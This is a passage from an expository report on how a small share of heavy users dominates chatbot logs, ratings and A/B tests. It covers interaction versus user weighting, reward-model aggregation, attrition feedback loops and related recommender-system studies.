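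The collection has since grown to 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of these users had only one conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations. If the rest of the 837 were similar, 0.03% of users produced about 7% of all conversations.

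Some of the busiest addresses are probably not individuals. The mean is 1.8 conversations per address and the standard deviation is 247.9, which is possible only if at least one address has more than 34,000. Hicke and Tomlinson started with about 3.2 million of the conversations and removed 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages. These were about 0.2% of the addresses but had about 21% of the conversations. A busy address might belong to a university, or to a program that sends the same translation request thousands of times. The effect on a developer's training data is much the same either way, since a few thousand addresses supply a fifth of it.

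*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) shows how much a few people can change the content of a dataset. The study combined addresses with very similar conversations to better approximate individual people. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the sample was limited to one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. A developer who trained on every conversation would therefore give fiction almost five times the weight it would have if each person counted once.

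Even WildChat's light users are unusual. Creative writing made up 21.6% of their conversations and programming 14.5%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% among Bing Copilot's light users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users overall most resemble Bing Copilot's heaviest users. They suggest this is because the site was on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers. Limiting each person to one conversation would not correct this skew. Researchers also train models on WildChat, so the skew can carry over to those models.

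A similar collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), holds a million conversations from about 210,000 users, again an average of about five each. Its published records include the text, the model's name, the language and moderation labels, but nothing that links two conversations to the same person, so readers can't tell whether a few people wrote most of the conversations.

### Who presses the buttons

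*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they gave. The researchers recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, seeking people who had submitted feedback. The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users, or even those who give feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or data science.

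Thumbs ratings were the most common kind of feedback, and 76% of respondents had used them. Fewer had judged whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first (63%) or written comments (29%). Of those who had used thumbs ratings, 53% said they did so at least half the time when using ChatGPT.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, but the association was weak, at 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is rare direct evidence on whether people who visit often, like Amina, also rate often, like Ruth. But the sample was chosen largely for giving feedback, so the association could be stronger or weaker among all users.

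The researchers asked the 152 people who wrote comments why they had done so. The most common reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by giving feedback on their own particular use, reporting faults and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons, although OpenAI had asked for feedback on harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's design helps explain this pattern. Users could easily judge a single answer, but they could not discuss a judgement with others or change it later. They also had to use ChatGPT before they could comment on it, which excludes anyone who avoids it because of how it behaves. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, 35% did not know they could. By May 2024 OpenAI had added preset complaint categories and choices between two answers.

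Rating appears to be much rarer in logs than these respondents' accounts imply. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, over nine weeks. They exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and gave a thumbs rating on about 200, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the users never rated anything, although the average user sent 97 messages. A model trained on those ratings would have learned from a minority of the users, even if everyone in that minority had given the same number of ratings.

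The answers that people choose to rate may be unusual too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that used thumbs ratings of Claude's answers, warns that people may rate mostly answers that were especially helpful or especially bad.

No developer appears to have published what share of its feedback comes from its most active users or most frequent raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not even find how many people rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could presumably calculate these figures from its own records.

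Researchers may be able to get part of the answer without OpenAI's help. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The files OpenAI sends include a list of the responses each person has rated, so a larger project could compare how much people rate with how much they write. It would also need to recruit light users, because everyone in that study had at least 100 conversations.

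## Why counting interactions gives heavy users more weight

By default, training treats each rating or edit as one example, so someone who supplies a hundred examples has a hundred times as much influence as someone who supplies one. This extra weight changes the model only if heavy users want something different from other users. The size of the change depends on how the developer averages the data, which users appear in it and which have already stopped using the product.

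### Two ways to average the same ratings

Training makes a model's average error as small as possible, and a developer can take that average over interactions or over people. Suppose M users supply N examples in total, user u supplies nᵤ of them, and ℓ is the model's error on one example. The two objectives are:

interaction weighting: minimise (1/N) × Σᵤ Σᵢ ℓᵤᵢ

user weighting: minimise (1/M) × Σᵤ [(1/nᵤ) × Σᵢ ℓᵤᵢ]

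Interaction weighting gives every example the same weight, so a user u who contributes nᵤ of the N examples has a weight of nᵤ/N. User weighting first averages each user's examples and then averages across users, so each of the M users has a weight of 1/M.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and compare two styles of answer, A and B.

| | 50 heavy users | 950 light users | All 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
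| Ratings per person | 100 | 2 | 6.9 on average |
| Total ratings | 5,000 | 1,900 | 6,900 |
| Share of people | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of ratings | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| How often they prefer A | 80% | 30% | 32.5%, counting each user equally |
| Ratings that A wins | 4,000 | 570 | 4,570, or 66% |

Interaction weighting would train the chatbot towards A and user weighting would train it towards B, from the same ratings. The gap between the two averages follows an exact rule:

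interaction average − user average = covariance of activity and preference / average activity

The covariance is positive when people who rate more also like A more, and zero when activity and preference are unrelated. Here it is 2.33, and dividing it by 6.9 gives a gap of 34 percentage points. If heavy and light users both preferred A 30% of the time, there would be no gap, even if their activity differed greatly.

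Training can make a model use an answer much more often than raters chose it. The usual reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. A wins 4,570 ratings to 2,330, so its score is 0.67 higher. If reinforcement learning with a penalty β for moving away from the starting model reaches its optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of using A by e^(0.67/β). A model that began with even odds would use A 66% of the time with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.2. With user weighting and β = 0.2, it would use A 2.5% of the time.

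Medical statisticians face the same choice when they study teeth. People with unhealthy mouths tend to have fewer teeth left, so an average over teeth looks healthier than an average over patients. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* gives dental health as one example of this problem. A standard remedy, according to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, is to divide each patient's weight by their number of measurements. User weighting does the same with each user's interactions.

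Either average can be appropriate. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guide to trials that randomise whole groups of people, allows researchers to weight either individuals or groups equally, depending on what they want to know. Similarly, a developer can reasonably count interactions if the goal is to reduce the total number of failed requests, or people if the goal is to make the product suit most of its users.

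*InitGen* (2026) provides direct evidence from an assistant that suggests ways to start an interaction. More active users generally clicked a larger share of the suggestions, so they supplied more records and stronger signals. Weighting the data to reduce their influence raised the overall click-through rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, mostly by improving results for people who had rarely responded before. A separate weight that favoured more reliable feedback raised click-through by 19.6%, so unequal activity was not the biggest problem in this data.

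### Why short tests over-represent frequent visitors

Heavy users also have extra weight in the A/B tests that developers run before releasing a model, because frequent users are more likely to appear during a test. The test's result may therefore not hold for all users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting error heavy-user bias.

Their example is a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, of whom 100 are heavy users. Heavy users therefore make up about two thirds of the people in the test but only half of all users.

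Someone who visits with probability p each day misses every day of a k-day test with probability (1 − p)^k, and so appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Length of test | Light users who appear | Heavy users' share of people in the test | Heavy users' share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 days | 75% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| 7 days | 99.2% | 50.2% | 66.7% |

Running a test for longer corrects the bias toward heavy users if each person counts once, because light users eventually appear. The bias remains if each interaction counts, because heavy users keep making two of every three visits. When a developer retrains every few hours, as Cursor can, each batch misses many light users, and the heavy users in it may also get extra weight because they interact more.

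The bias disappears quickly in this example because even the light users visit every other day on average. Many products also have people who visit once a month or less. Wang and colleagues let p vary across the population and study a common measure, the average effect per user per day. They find that

bias ≈ Δ × f(0) / k,

where Δ is the true effect and f(0) is the density of people who hardly ever visit. Doubling the length of a test therefore only halves the bias.

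For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of all users has not appeared after k days. These users contribute nothing to the total effect, but they belong in the average. Leaving them out means dividing the right total by too few people, which gives an estimate of Δ + Δ/k.

Wang and colleagues remove most of this error with the jackknife, a method that compares an estimate from all the data with estimates that each leave some of it out. If a k-day test gives h(k) = a + b/k, where a is the true effect and b is unknown, then

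k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = a,

because the two b terms cancel. To get a steadier value for h(k − 1), they leave out each day in turn and average the results.

They tested this on simulated 14-day experiments with 1,000 users in each group and a true effect of 0.333, repeating each simulation 100 times. They also tried the block bootstrap, another method that resamples the data.

| Simulated case | Error without correction | Error with jackknife | Error with block bootstrap |
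|---|---|---|---|
| The effect stays constant | 0.0220 | −0.0022 | 0.0080 |
| The effect includes a novelty boost | 0.0373 | 0.0132 | 0.0232 |

The jackknife removed almost all the error in the first case, which matched its assumptions, and about two thirds in the second, which did not. The method also assumes that the change being tested does not affect how often people visit. This assumption is hard to meet when the change is a new chatbot model that the developer hopes will bring people back.

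Under this model, the test exaggerates the effect but does not reverse its direction. The test can reverse the direction when the effect is measured per day of use. Suppose a new feature saves heavy users two minutes on each day they visit and slows light users down by three. In the 200-user example, a one-day test would show an average saving of 20 seconds, while the average across all 200 users is a loss of 30 seconds.

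The estimated effect in a real test can also change as more people enter it. Wang, Huang and Han (2025), in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, describe a nine-day test of search rankings on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform, with 333,870 people. The new ranking favoured content that people had viewed in the previous week. It appeared to increase clicks over the first four days, but by the fifth day the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that active users entered the test first and that the new ranking had more data on their recent behaviour.

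Such cases may be uncommon. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared two rules at Microsoft for deciding which users and days to include in a test. The resulting bias was small and did not change release decisions, but the paper left differences between heavy and light users to future work.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. However, participants thought short-term measures might work less well for new products and radical changes. Retraining a chatbot may sometimes be a radical change.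 The report also lists differences between the people in a test and the target population as an open challenge.

### What one reward model learns when people disagree

To correct the worked example, a developer would need to know which ratings came from heavy users, but a standard reward model receives only the request and the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input.

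They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on these customers' choices favours answers that leave the grants out. This saves most students a little reading, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

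Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. To illustrate with numbers from one of their proofs, suppose a chatbot can reply to a budgeting question with a spreadsheet, a paragraph or a link.

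| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against the paragraph, 60% against the link | 60% |
| Paragraph | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against the spreadsheet, 90% against the link | 65% |
| Link | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against the spreadsheet, 10% against the paragraph | 25% |

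The reward model gives the paragraph the highest score because almost everyone prefers it to the link. Yet the spreadsheet has more than twice the average value, and most raters prefer it to either the paragraph or the link.

With interaction weighting, these percentages are shares of ratings rather than of people. If the people who like the spreadsheet became more active and supplied 70% of the ratings, its average win rate would rise to 70% and the paragraph's would fall to 61%. The reward model would then score the spreadsheet higher, although nobody had changed their mind. This would raise average value, but only because the more active people happened to have the most to gain.

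Weighting feedback by user would not show how strongly people feel. Suppose half of users prefer a new answer to the old one. The new answer is better on average if each of them gains 3 units of value and everyone else loses 1, but worse if they gain 1 and everyone else loses 3. The ratings split evenly in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases using these comparisons alone.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the raters, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the ranking that gives each user's reward equal weight. Removing user IDs can therefore take away information needed to weight users equally.

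A developer can still detect some disagreement without IDs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings without labelling which was which. In one version of the method, the text of the request and answer explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed ratings, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. A wide range of scores is therefore a warning that raters disagree, but it does not show whether heavy users are on one side.

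*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models score decisive answers about as highly when annotators disagree as when they agree, so the scores often don't show the disagreement.

### When badly served users leave

So far, the same people have stayed in the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when a developer retrains a model repeatedly and users leave if it serves them badly. In their model, each group of users changes from one round to the next as follows:

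users next round = users now × retention rate + new users

A group's retention rate falls as the model's error rate for that group rises. Suppose 1,000 new people join each of two groups every round, and the share of users who leave each round equals the group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate would settle at 10,000 users, and a group with a 40% error rate at 2,500. The larger group would then supply 80% of the training data, so training would favour it further.

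A model that starts out fair can still drift toward one group's preference. Hashimoto and colleagues consider two equal groups, one wanting a setting of −1 and the other +1. A model that minimises average squared error starts at 0, which suits both groups equally. If people stay with probability e^(−error), a small lead for one group grows by about 10% per round at first. If the model minimises absolute error instead, it jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as that group has one extra member.

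The researchers also simulated a classifier that began with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, one group shrank and its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

Departures can also mislead a developer who counts every user equally. In the example of the chatbot with 1,000 users, suppose that each person always prefers the same style, with 325 preferring A and 675 preferring B. Interaction weighting leads the developer to choose A. If 30% of the remaining B supporters leave after each round and nobody replaces them, about 557 users remain after three rounds, and 58% of them prefer A. A developer who then switched to user weighting would still choose A, although only about a third of the original users preferred it.

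Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average:

minimise the highest average error under any reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original

The smaller the group a developer wants to protect, the larger this distance must be. In practice, training ignores examples with an error below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount above the threshold. With a threshold of 1, errors of 0.5, 2 and 4 contribute 0, 1 and 9. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst, and the developer doesn't need to know who they are.

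They tested this on autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the mix of dialects and trained each system with either the average or the worst-case objective. They then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets in one dialect with help from one of the systems, rated that system from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using it.

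The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. With the worst-case objective, median satisfaction with the minority dialect was 4.0 instead of 3.7, and retention was 85% instead of 70%. Results for the majority dialect fell slightly. Nobody left a product in this experiment, and participants copied tweets in a dialect they might not have spoken. Apple has evidence on users who leave a real product.

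The study compared dialects rather than activity levels, so applying it to heavy users is an inference. If light users have weaker habits, a worse model may drive them away first, leaving heavy users with an even larger share of the data. In open feedback systems, the worst-case objective may also give extra weight to spam and deliberately false ratings, because they produce high errors like those of a neglected group.

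### Heavy use without much benefit

A developer might accept some extra weight for heavy users, reasoning that they value the product most. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using the example of a guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away.

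Their model of an online feed divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gains an average value v from each item while still interested, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self insists on one more item with probability p, a quality that the researchers call moreishness. For someone who chooses to visit,

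expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both q and p increase use, but p reduces the benefit. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| What keeps the user there | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some interest | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some interest and a strong impulse | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
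| Some interest and a stronger impulse | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Two people can therefore view ten items each, with one benefiting greatly and the other not at all. If the impulse became any stronger, the second person would decide on reflection to stop visiting. The developer would see use rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

Use can also rise without any impulsive behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that needs ten messages to fix a spreadsheet creates more interactions than one that fixes it immediately, so under interaction weighting, the person it served badly may supply more training data. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches for the same task, but gradually returned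 less often.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use gives nearly the best result for users if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. To check whether a product meets these conditions, a developer could survey people after sessions of different lengths and see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. It could also count how many people still visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the product has become more moreish but less worth visiting.

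This theory describes feeds and includes no measurements of chatbots. It also assumes that people have fixed tastes and can accurately predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. Still, it shows why message counts alone can't justify giving someone more influence.

### When extra weight does little harm

If heavy and light users want the same things, heavy users' extra weight is useful, and user weighting discards information by giving a light user's two ratings as much influence as a heavy user's hundred. If everyone in the worked example had the same preferences and were equally consistent, applying user weighting to the 6,900 ratings collected would estimate those preferences only about as precisely as 2,100 equally weighted ratings would.

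Even when people's preferences differ, counting interactions doesn't skew the result if those differences are unrelated to how active people are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged results from 44 cases both by counting each pair of answers equally and by counting each annotator equally. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category. But this may not hold for product users. On Bing Copilot, users' first conversations already differed according to how active they later became.

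Extra weight also matters less if the model can distinguish different kinds of users. Suppose heavy users mostly ask about code and light users mostly ask about cooking. A reward model can learn to favour A for code and B for cooking, even though most of its data concerns code. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw something similar with ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Most requests in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the reward models used the request to determine which standard to apply. The researchers had to relabel half the data to prevent this.

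This works only if the input contains the clue and the data includes enough examples from light users. When a beginner and an expert ask the same question in the same words, the model needs to know something about the person. *CoPL* (2025) studies personalised reward models for people who have given few ratings, including a test with 10,000 artificial users who give eight each. Light users in the worked example give only two. Someone who chooses A once and B once is hard to classify, because a typical heavy user has a 32% chance of making those choices and a typical light user has a 42% chance.

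Heavy users may also be better judges. In one simulation by Cai and Li, one group of users has an average attentiveness of 0.8 and another has 0.2. Each rating from a typical user in the first group then contains at least 16 times as much information about what people would prefer. If heavy users were the more attentive group, a developer would be right to rely on them more.

Cai and Li did not link attentiveness to activity, though, and someone who rates hundreds of answers may become careless. Better judgement also helps only when people share a goal. An experienced programmer may be better than a beginner at spotting code that will fail, and both want code that works. But the programmer has no special authority on how much explanation the beginner needs. A developer could therefore reasonably give experienced users more weight on whether an answer is correct, but give all users equal weight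 on how the chatbot should present it.

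## What recommender systems and voice assistants show

Recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts a person sees, learned from usage logs long before chatbots did. Researchers have compared how well these systems serve active and inactive users, and how useful each group's data is. Their results support some worries about heavy users and weaken others.

### Requests that disappear from the logs

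In theory, people stop using a product that serves them badly, so they drop out of its data. Apple's researchers tested this on a voice assistant in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). They sampled about 14,000 US smartphone users from two weeks in August 2021 and randomly picked one request from each. Reviewers judged whether the assistant's answer had helped. The researchers then compared how soon people came back after helpful and unhelpful answers, adjusting for the device, the kind of request and how active each person had been before.

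About 24 hours later, when the gap was widest, people who had received an unhelpful answer were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned than people who hadn't. After about a week, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Unhelpful answers weren't assigned at random, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

The second part of the study followed 5,000 users over six months. The researchers treated people who made no requests in the first 60 days as new users. They measured how unusual each request was by its perplexity, a score that is higher for sentences that are harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scores 20.4.

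New users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than existing users' in the first month, but the two groups gradually converged. Some newcomers learned to ask for what the assistant could do, and others left. Requests from those who stayed had an average perplexity of 7.5, compared with 10.6 for those who soon stopped using the assistant. In the first sample, about 20% of high-perplexity requests got unhelpful answers, compared with 7% of other requests.

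The logs therefore fill up with requests that the assistant already handles well. A developer who trains on these logs will see few questions about inches of snow, even if many people would like to ask them. The study compared new and existing users rather than heavy and light ones, so any conclusion about heavy users is an inference.

Xiu and colleagues also calculated how losing dissatisfied users could distort a satisfaction survey. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 40 are not. If 30% of the dissatisfied users are gone by the time of the survey, 28 remain, and satisfaction appears to be 60/88, or 68%. The researchers chose that 30-point gap for illustration, and it is about nine times the largest gap they measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, the same calculation gives 60.8%, so one bad answer distorts a survey very little. New users who leave for good could distort it more, but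 the researchers did not estimate by how much.

### Models trained on their predecessors' choices

A recommender's logs also lack reactions to anything it never showed. Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins, ran into this problem with Related Pins, which suggests images similar to the one a person is viewing. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's first three years. The first ranking model learned from reactions to results that no ranking model had sorted, and it made users over 30% more likely to save and click on suggestions. Months later, the engineers trained a new model on newer logs, using the same inputs, but it could not beat the old one.

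Pinterest explained that a ranking model has to sort about 1,000 candidate images, but the newer logs contained reactions only to images that the old model had ranked highly. It therefore began showing randomly chosen images in random order for a small percentage of requests. Models trained on this smaller dataset outperformed those trained on the ordinary logs, although the paper does not give the size of the improvement.

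Randomising the images corrects for bias in which images people saw, but frequent visitors can still be overrepresented. Pinterest randomised individual requests, so these visitors presumably supplied more of the random data too.

Pinterest had a related problem outside the United States. Most images came with English text, and local-language images had attracted little engagement, so the models ranked them lower. Moving local images up the list did little because few of them were among the candidates, so the engineers built a separate candidate list for each language. Together with other changes, this raised the share of local results from 9% to 54%. Light users of any product could face the same difficulty, because giving their feedback more weight does not help if the system never offers what they want.

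Later work tried to measure how much harm the loop itself does. Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, simulated 1,000 users from each of two sets of real ratings. They studied popularity bias, which here means that popular items reach a larger share of the people who would like them than less popular items do. The simulated recommender showed 20 items on each of 40,000 visits and retrained every 50 visits.

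The bias rose quickly and stayed high when the recommender learned from clicks on its own suggestions, and still grew, but much more slowly, when it learned only from clicks on random ones. The researchers conclude that the loop makes the bias worse, but that the bias comes mainly from differences in how many people like each item and from the model's tendency to favour items with many clicks. The version without a loop also had much less training data. In separate tests, more data increased the bias up to a point, so the loop may not account for the whole difference.

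Similar loops now occur in AI chat products that suggest questions to ask. *Bridging Passive and Active* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most popular 1% of these suggestions at ByteDance took up 70% of the space. Simply adding questions that users had typed themselves to the training data made the model's predictions worse, partly because people phrase their own questions differently from the polished suggestions. The researchers then trained the model to ignore this difference in style and corrected for how common each topic was.

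In a live test, this version showed 31% more distinct suggestions, and users clicked on 57% more distinct ones. The number of days people used the product rose by only 0.04%. Typed questions give a chatbot's developer evidence of what users wanted but the suggestions missed, which a list of films cannot provide. But people who type more questions presumably supply more of that evidence, and the study did not examine heavy users separately.

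### Do active users get better recommendations?

*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared heavy and light users directly. The researchers used Amazon reviews in three product categories and defined active users as the 5% with the most interactions. They tested how well several recommenders ranked products that each person had chosen but that were kept out of training. The table gives results for NeuMF, a recommender based on a neural network. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the chosen products appear nearer the top.

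| Category | Most active 5%, before and after re-ranking | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 61.8 → 40.9 | 32.7 → 35.9 | 35.1 → 36.3 |
| Grocery | 68.3 → 50.0 | 36.1 → 39.2 | 38.9 → 40.1 |
| Health | 61.7 → 42.6 | 30.9 → 33.5 | 33.6 → 34.3 |

Before re-ranking, the active users' scores were almost twice as high as everyone else's. Re-ranking leaves the trained model unchanged. It picks ten products for each person from a longer list, choosing those with the highest predicted appeal while limiting the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Active users' scores fell by about 20 points and the other users' scores rose by about three. The average rose because the other users were 95% of the total.

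Part of the loss may come from the way Li and colleagues measured the difference they were limiting. They used another accuracy score, F1, which for a list of ten products is

F1 = 2 × correct products in the list / (10 + correct products available).

A perfect list gets an F1 score of 57% for a user with four products to find, but only 18% for a user with one. Active users tend to have more products to find, so narrowing the F1 gap between active and less active users can mean giving active users worse lists, even when the recommender serves both groups equally well.

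Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, also note that the method's re-ranking step had access to the correct answers, which a live system would lack. They repeated the work with estimates instead, using eight datasets and six recommenders, and grouped people both by activity and by their taste for popular items. On average, re-ranking narrowed the gap between groups by 41.7% and raised overall accuracy by 4.4%. Even before re-ranking, two of the six recommenders served the less active users better on data from the music site Last.fm.

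*Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite of Li and colleagues' result from the same year. It tested five recommenders on four datasets, each covering ten years. The recommenders had to predict only one item for each person, the last one they had interacted with, so active users had no advantage in the scoring. In most cases, the more active half of users got worse recommendations than the less active half. People who had used the product recently got better recommendations, however active they had been overall. Ji and colleagues suggest that old interactions make a recommender worse at predicting what someone wants now.

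The two studies also used different cutoffs between active and inactive users, so a small group of the most active users could still be better served. However, most of these datasets left out people with fewer than five or ten interactions, so the lightest users, who matter most to the question, are missing from both sides of the comparison.

Training can improve results for less active users without making them worse for active users. *MCLMR* (2026) tests a training method designed to separate people's preferences from hidden influences on their behaviour. On three shopping datasets, the method outperformed an earlier one for both the most active 20% of users and the rest, with larger relative gains for the less active group.

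### When active users' data helps other people

Even if active users get better recommendations, their data may improve other people's too. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, tested this with location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They split users at the median for activity and at the median for the popularity of the items they chose. "Power-niche" users, who are active and prefer less popular items, were about a quarter of users but supplied 38–45% of interactions.

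The researchers trained a recommender on a random fifth of users. They then added people from one of the four groups, retrained it and measured how much the recommendations improved for the original fifth. Adding power-niche users improved overall accuracy the most in all three datasets. It also improved accuracy for people with niche tastes by up to 10%, the largest gain of any group in two datasets and the second largest in the third.

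They added equal numbers of people, but a power-niche user supplied about three to four times as many interactions as a light user with niche tastes, so some of the benefit came simply from having more data. But power-niche users supplied only 3–19% more interactions each than active users with mainstream tastes, and their data was still more valuable. Unusual tastes probably matter because recommenders learn which items go together. Someone who reviews 200 obscure novels connects books that few other people have read, while another fan of bestsellers mostly repeats patterns already in the data.

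This finding is compatible with the one from Li and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how good each group's own recommendations were, while Liu, Weis and colleagues measured how much each group's data helped a mixed sample of users. A film enthusiast can receive excellent recommendations while their data also helps a casual viewer find a little-known documentary. Re-ranking can change who gets the best recommendations without removing the enthusiast's data from training.

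The value of this data does not mean that every interaction should count equally. Liu, Weis and colleagues also tried giving each user a weight of

(number of interactions)^α,

where α = 0 is user weighting and α = 1 is interaction weighting. With α = 0.5, someone with 100 interactions has ten times the weight of someone with one, instead of 100 times. They tested five values of α on two recommenders and three datasets, alongside different weights for unpopular items. The most accurate setting lay strictly between the two extremes in four of the six cases. One of the others favoured user weighting and the other favoured interaction weighting.

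### A profile for each user or one model for everyone

These results carry over to chatbots only in part, because most recommenders store something about each user. A common design represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates

predicted interest = user's vector · item's vector,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the first number stands for horror and the second for comedy. A horror fan with the vector (0.9, 0.1) has a predicted interest of 0.82 in a film with the vector (0.9, 0.1), while a comedy fan with (0.1, 0.9) has a predicted interest of 0.18. The same recommender can therefore give them different films, even if the horror fan supplied far more of the training data.

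Heavy users still affect other people, because everyone shares the items' vectors. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) tested how much one person's behaviour could change a random other person's recommendations in a system of this kind. On average, the 30 most active users could cause larger changes than 30 moderately active users.

Some recommenders also take direct account of how active each user is. *AdaF^2M^2* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the company behind the video app Douyin, warns that 5% of users or items can account for over 80% of the training examples and probably dominate what the model learns. Its system receives how many days each person opened the app in the past week and month, so it can rely on a detailed history for a frequent viewer and on general facts, such as age or a video's theme, for someone who rarely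 visits. *iAgent* (2025) uses a language model to build a separate profile from each less active user's own feedback, so that other people's behaviour does not affect the profile.

A chatbot without such a profile can tailor its answers to a user only from the conversation, so training it on Tomas's feedback can also change the answers Amina gets. ChatGPT's memory can adapt answers to one person, but the underlying weights are shared by all users. Recommenders can serve active users better partly because they have more data on each of them, so their results are weak evidence that a chatbot will serve its heavy users better. Heavy users could affect everyone else more in a chatbot than in a recommender, though none of these studies measured that effect.

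The problem of gaps in the logs applies more directly to chatbots. People can learn not to ask a chatbot for things it does badly, just as Apple's users did, and the developer sees no reactions to answers the model never gives. Pinterest's remedy is harder to copy, because a random choice among 1,000 related images is still a reasonable suggestion, while a random string of words is useless. A developer can show users two answers sampled from the current model, but both will usually be answers the model was already likely to give. Including some answers from older or differently trained models would show users a wider range, but some answers would be worse and less of the data would be on-policy.

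## Experiments that train on logged conversations

Researchers who cannot retrain ChatGPT and watch its users react can still train smaller models on logged conversations. Most of these experiments use WildChat, whose users are unusual even among chatbot users. Few were designed to study heavy users, but the choice of which conversations to keep affects how much weight heavy users get.

### Finding feedback in a saved chat

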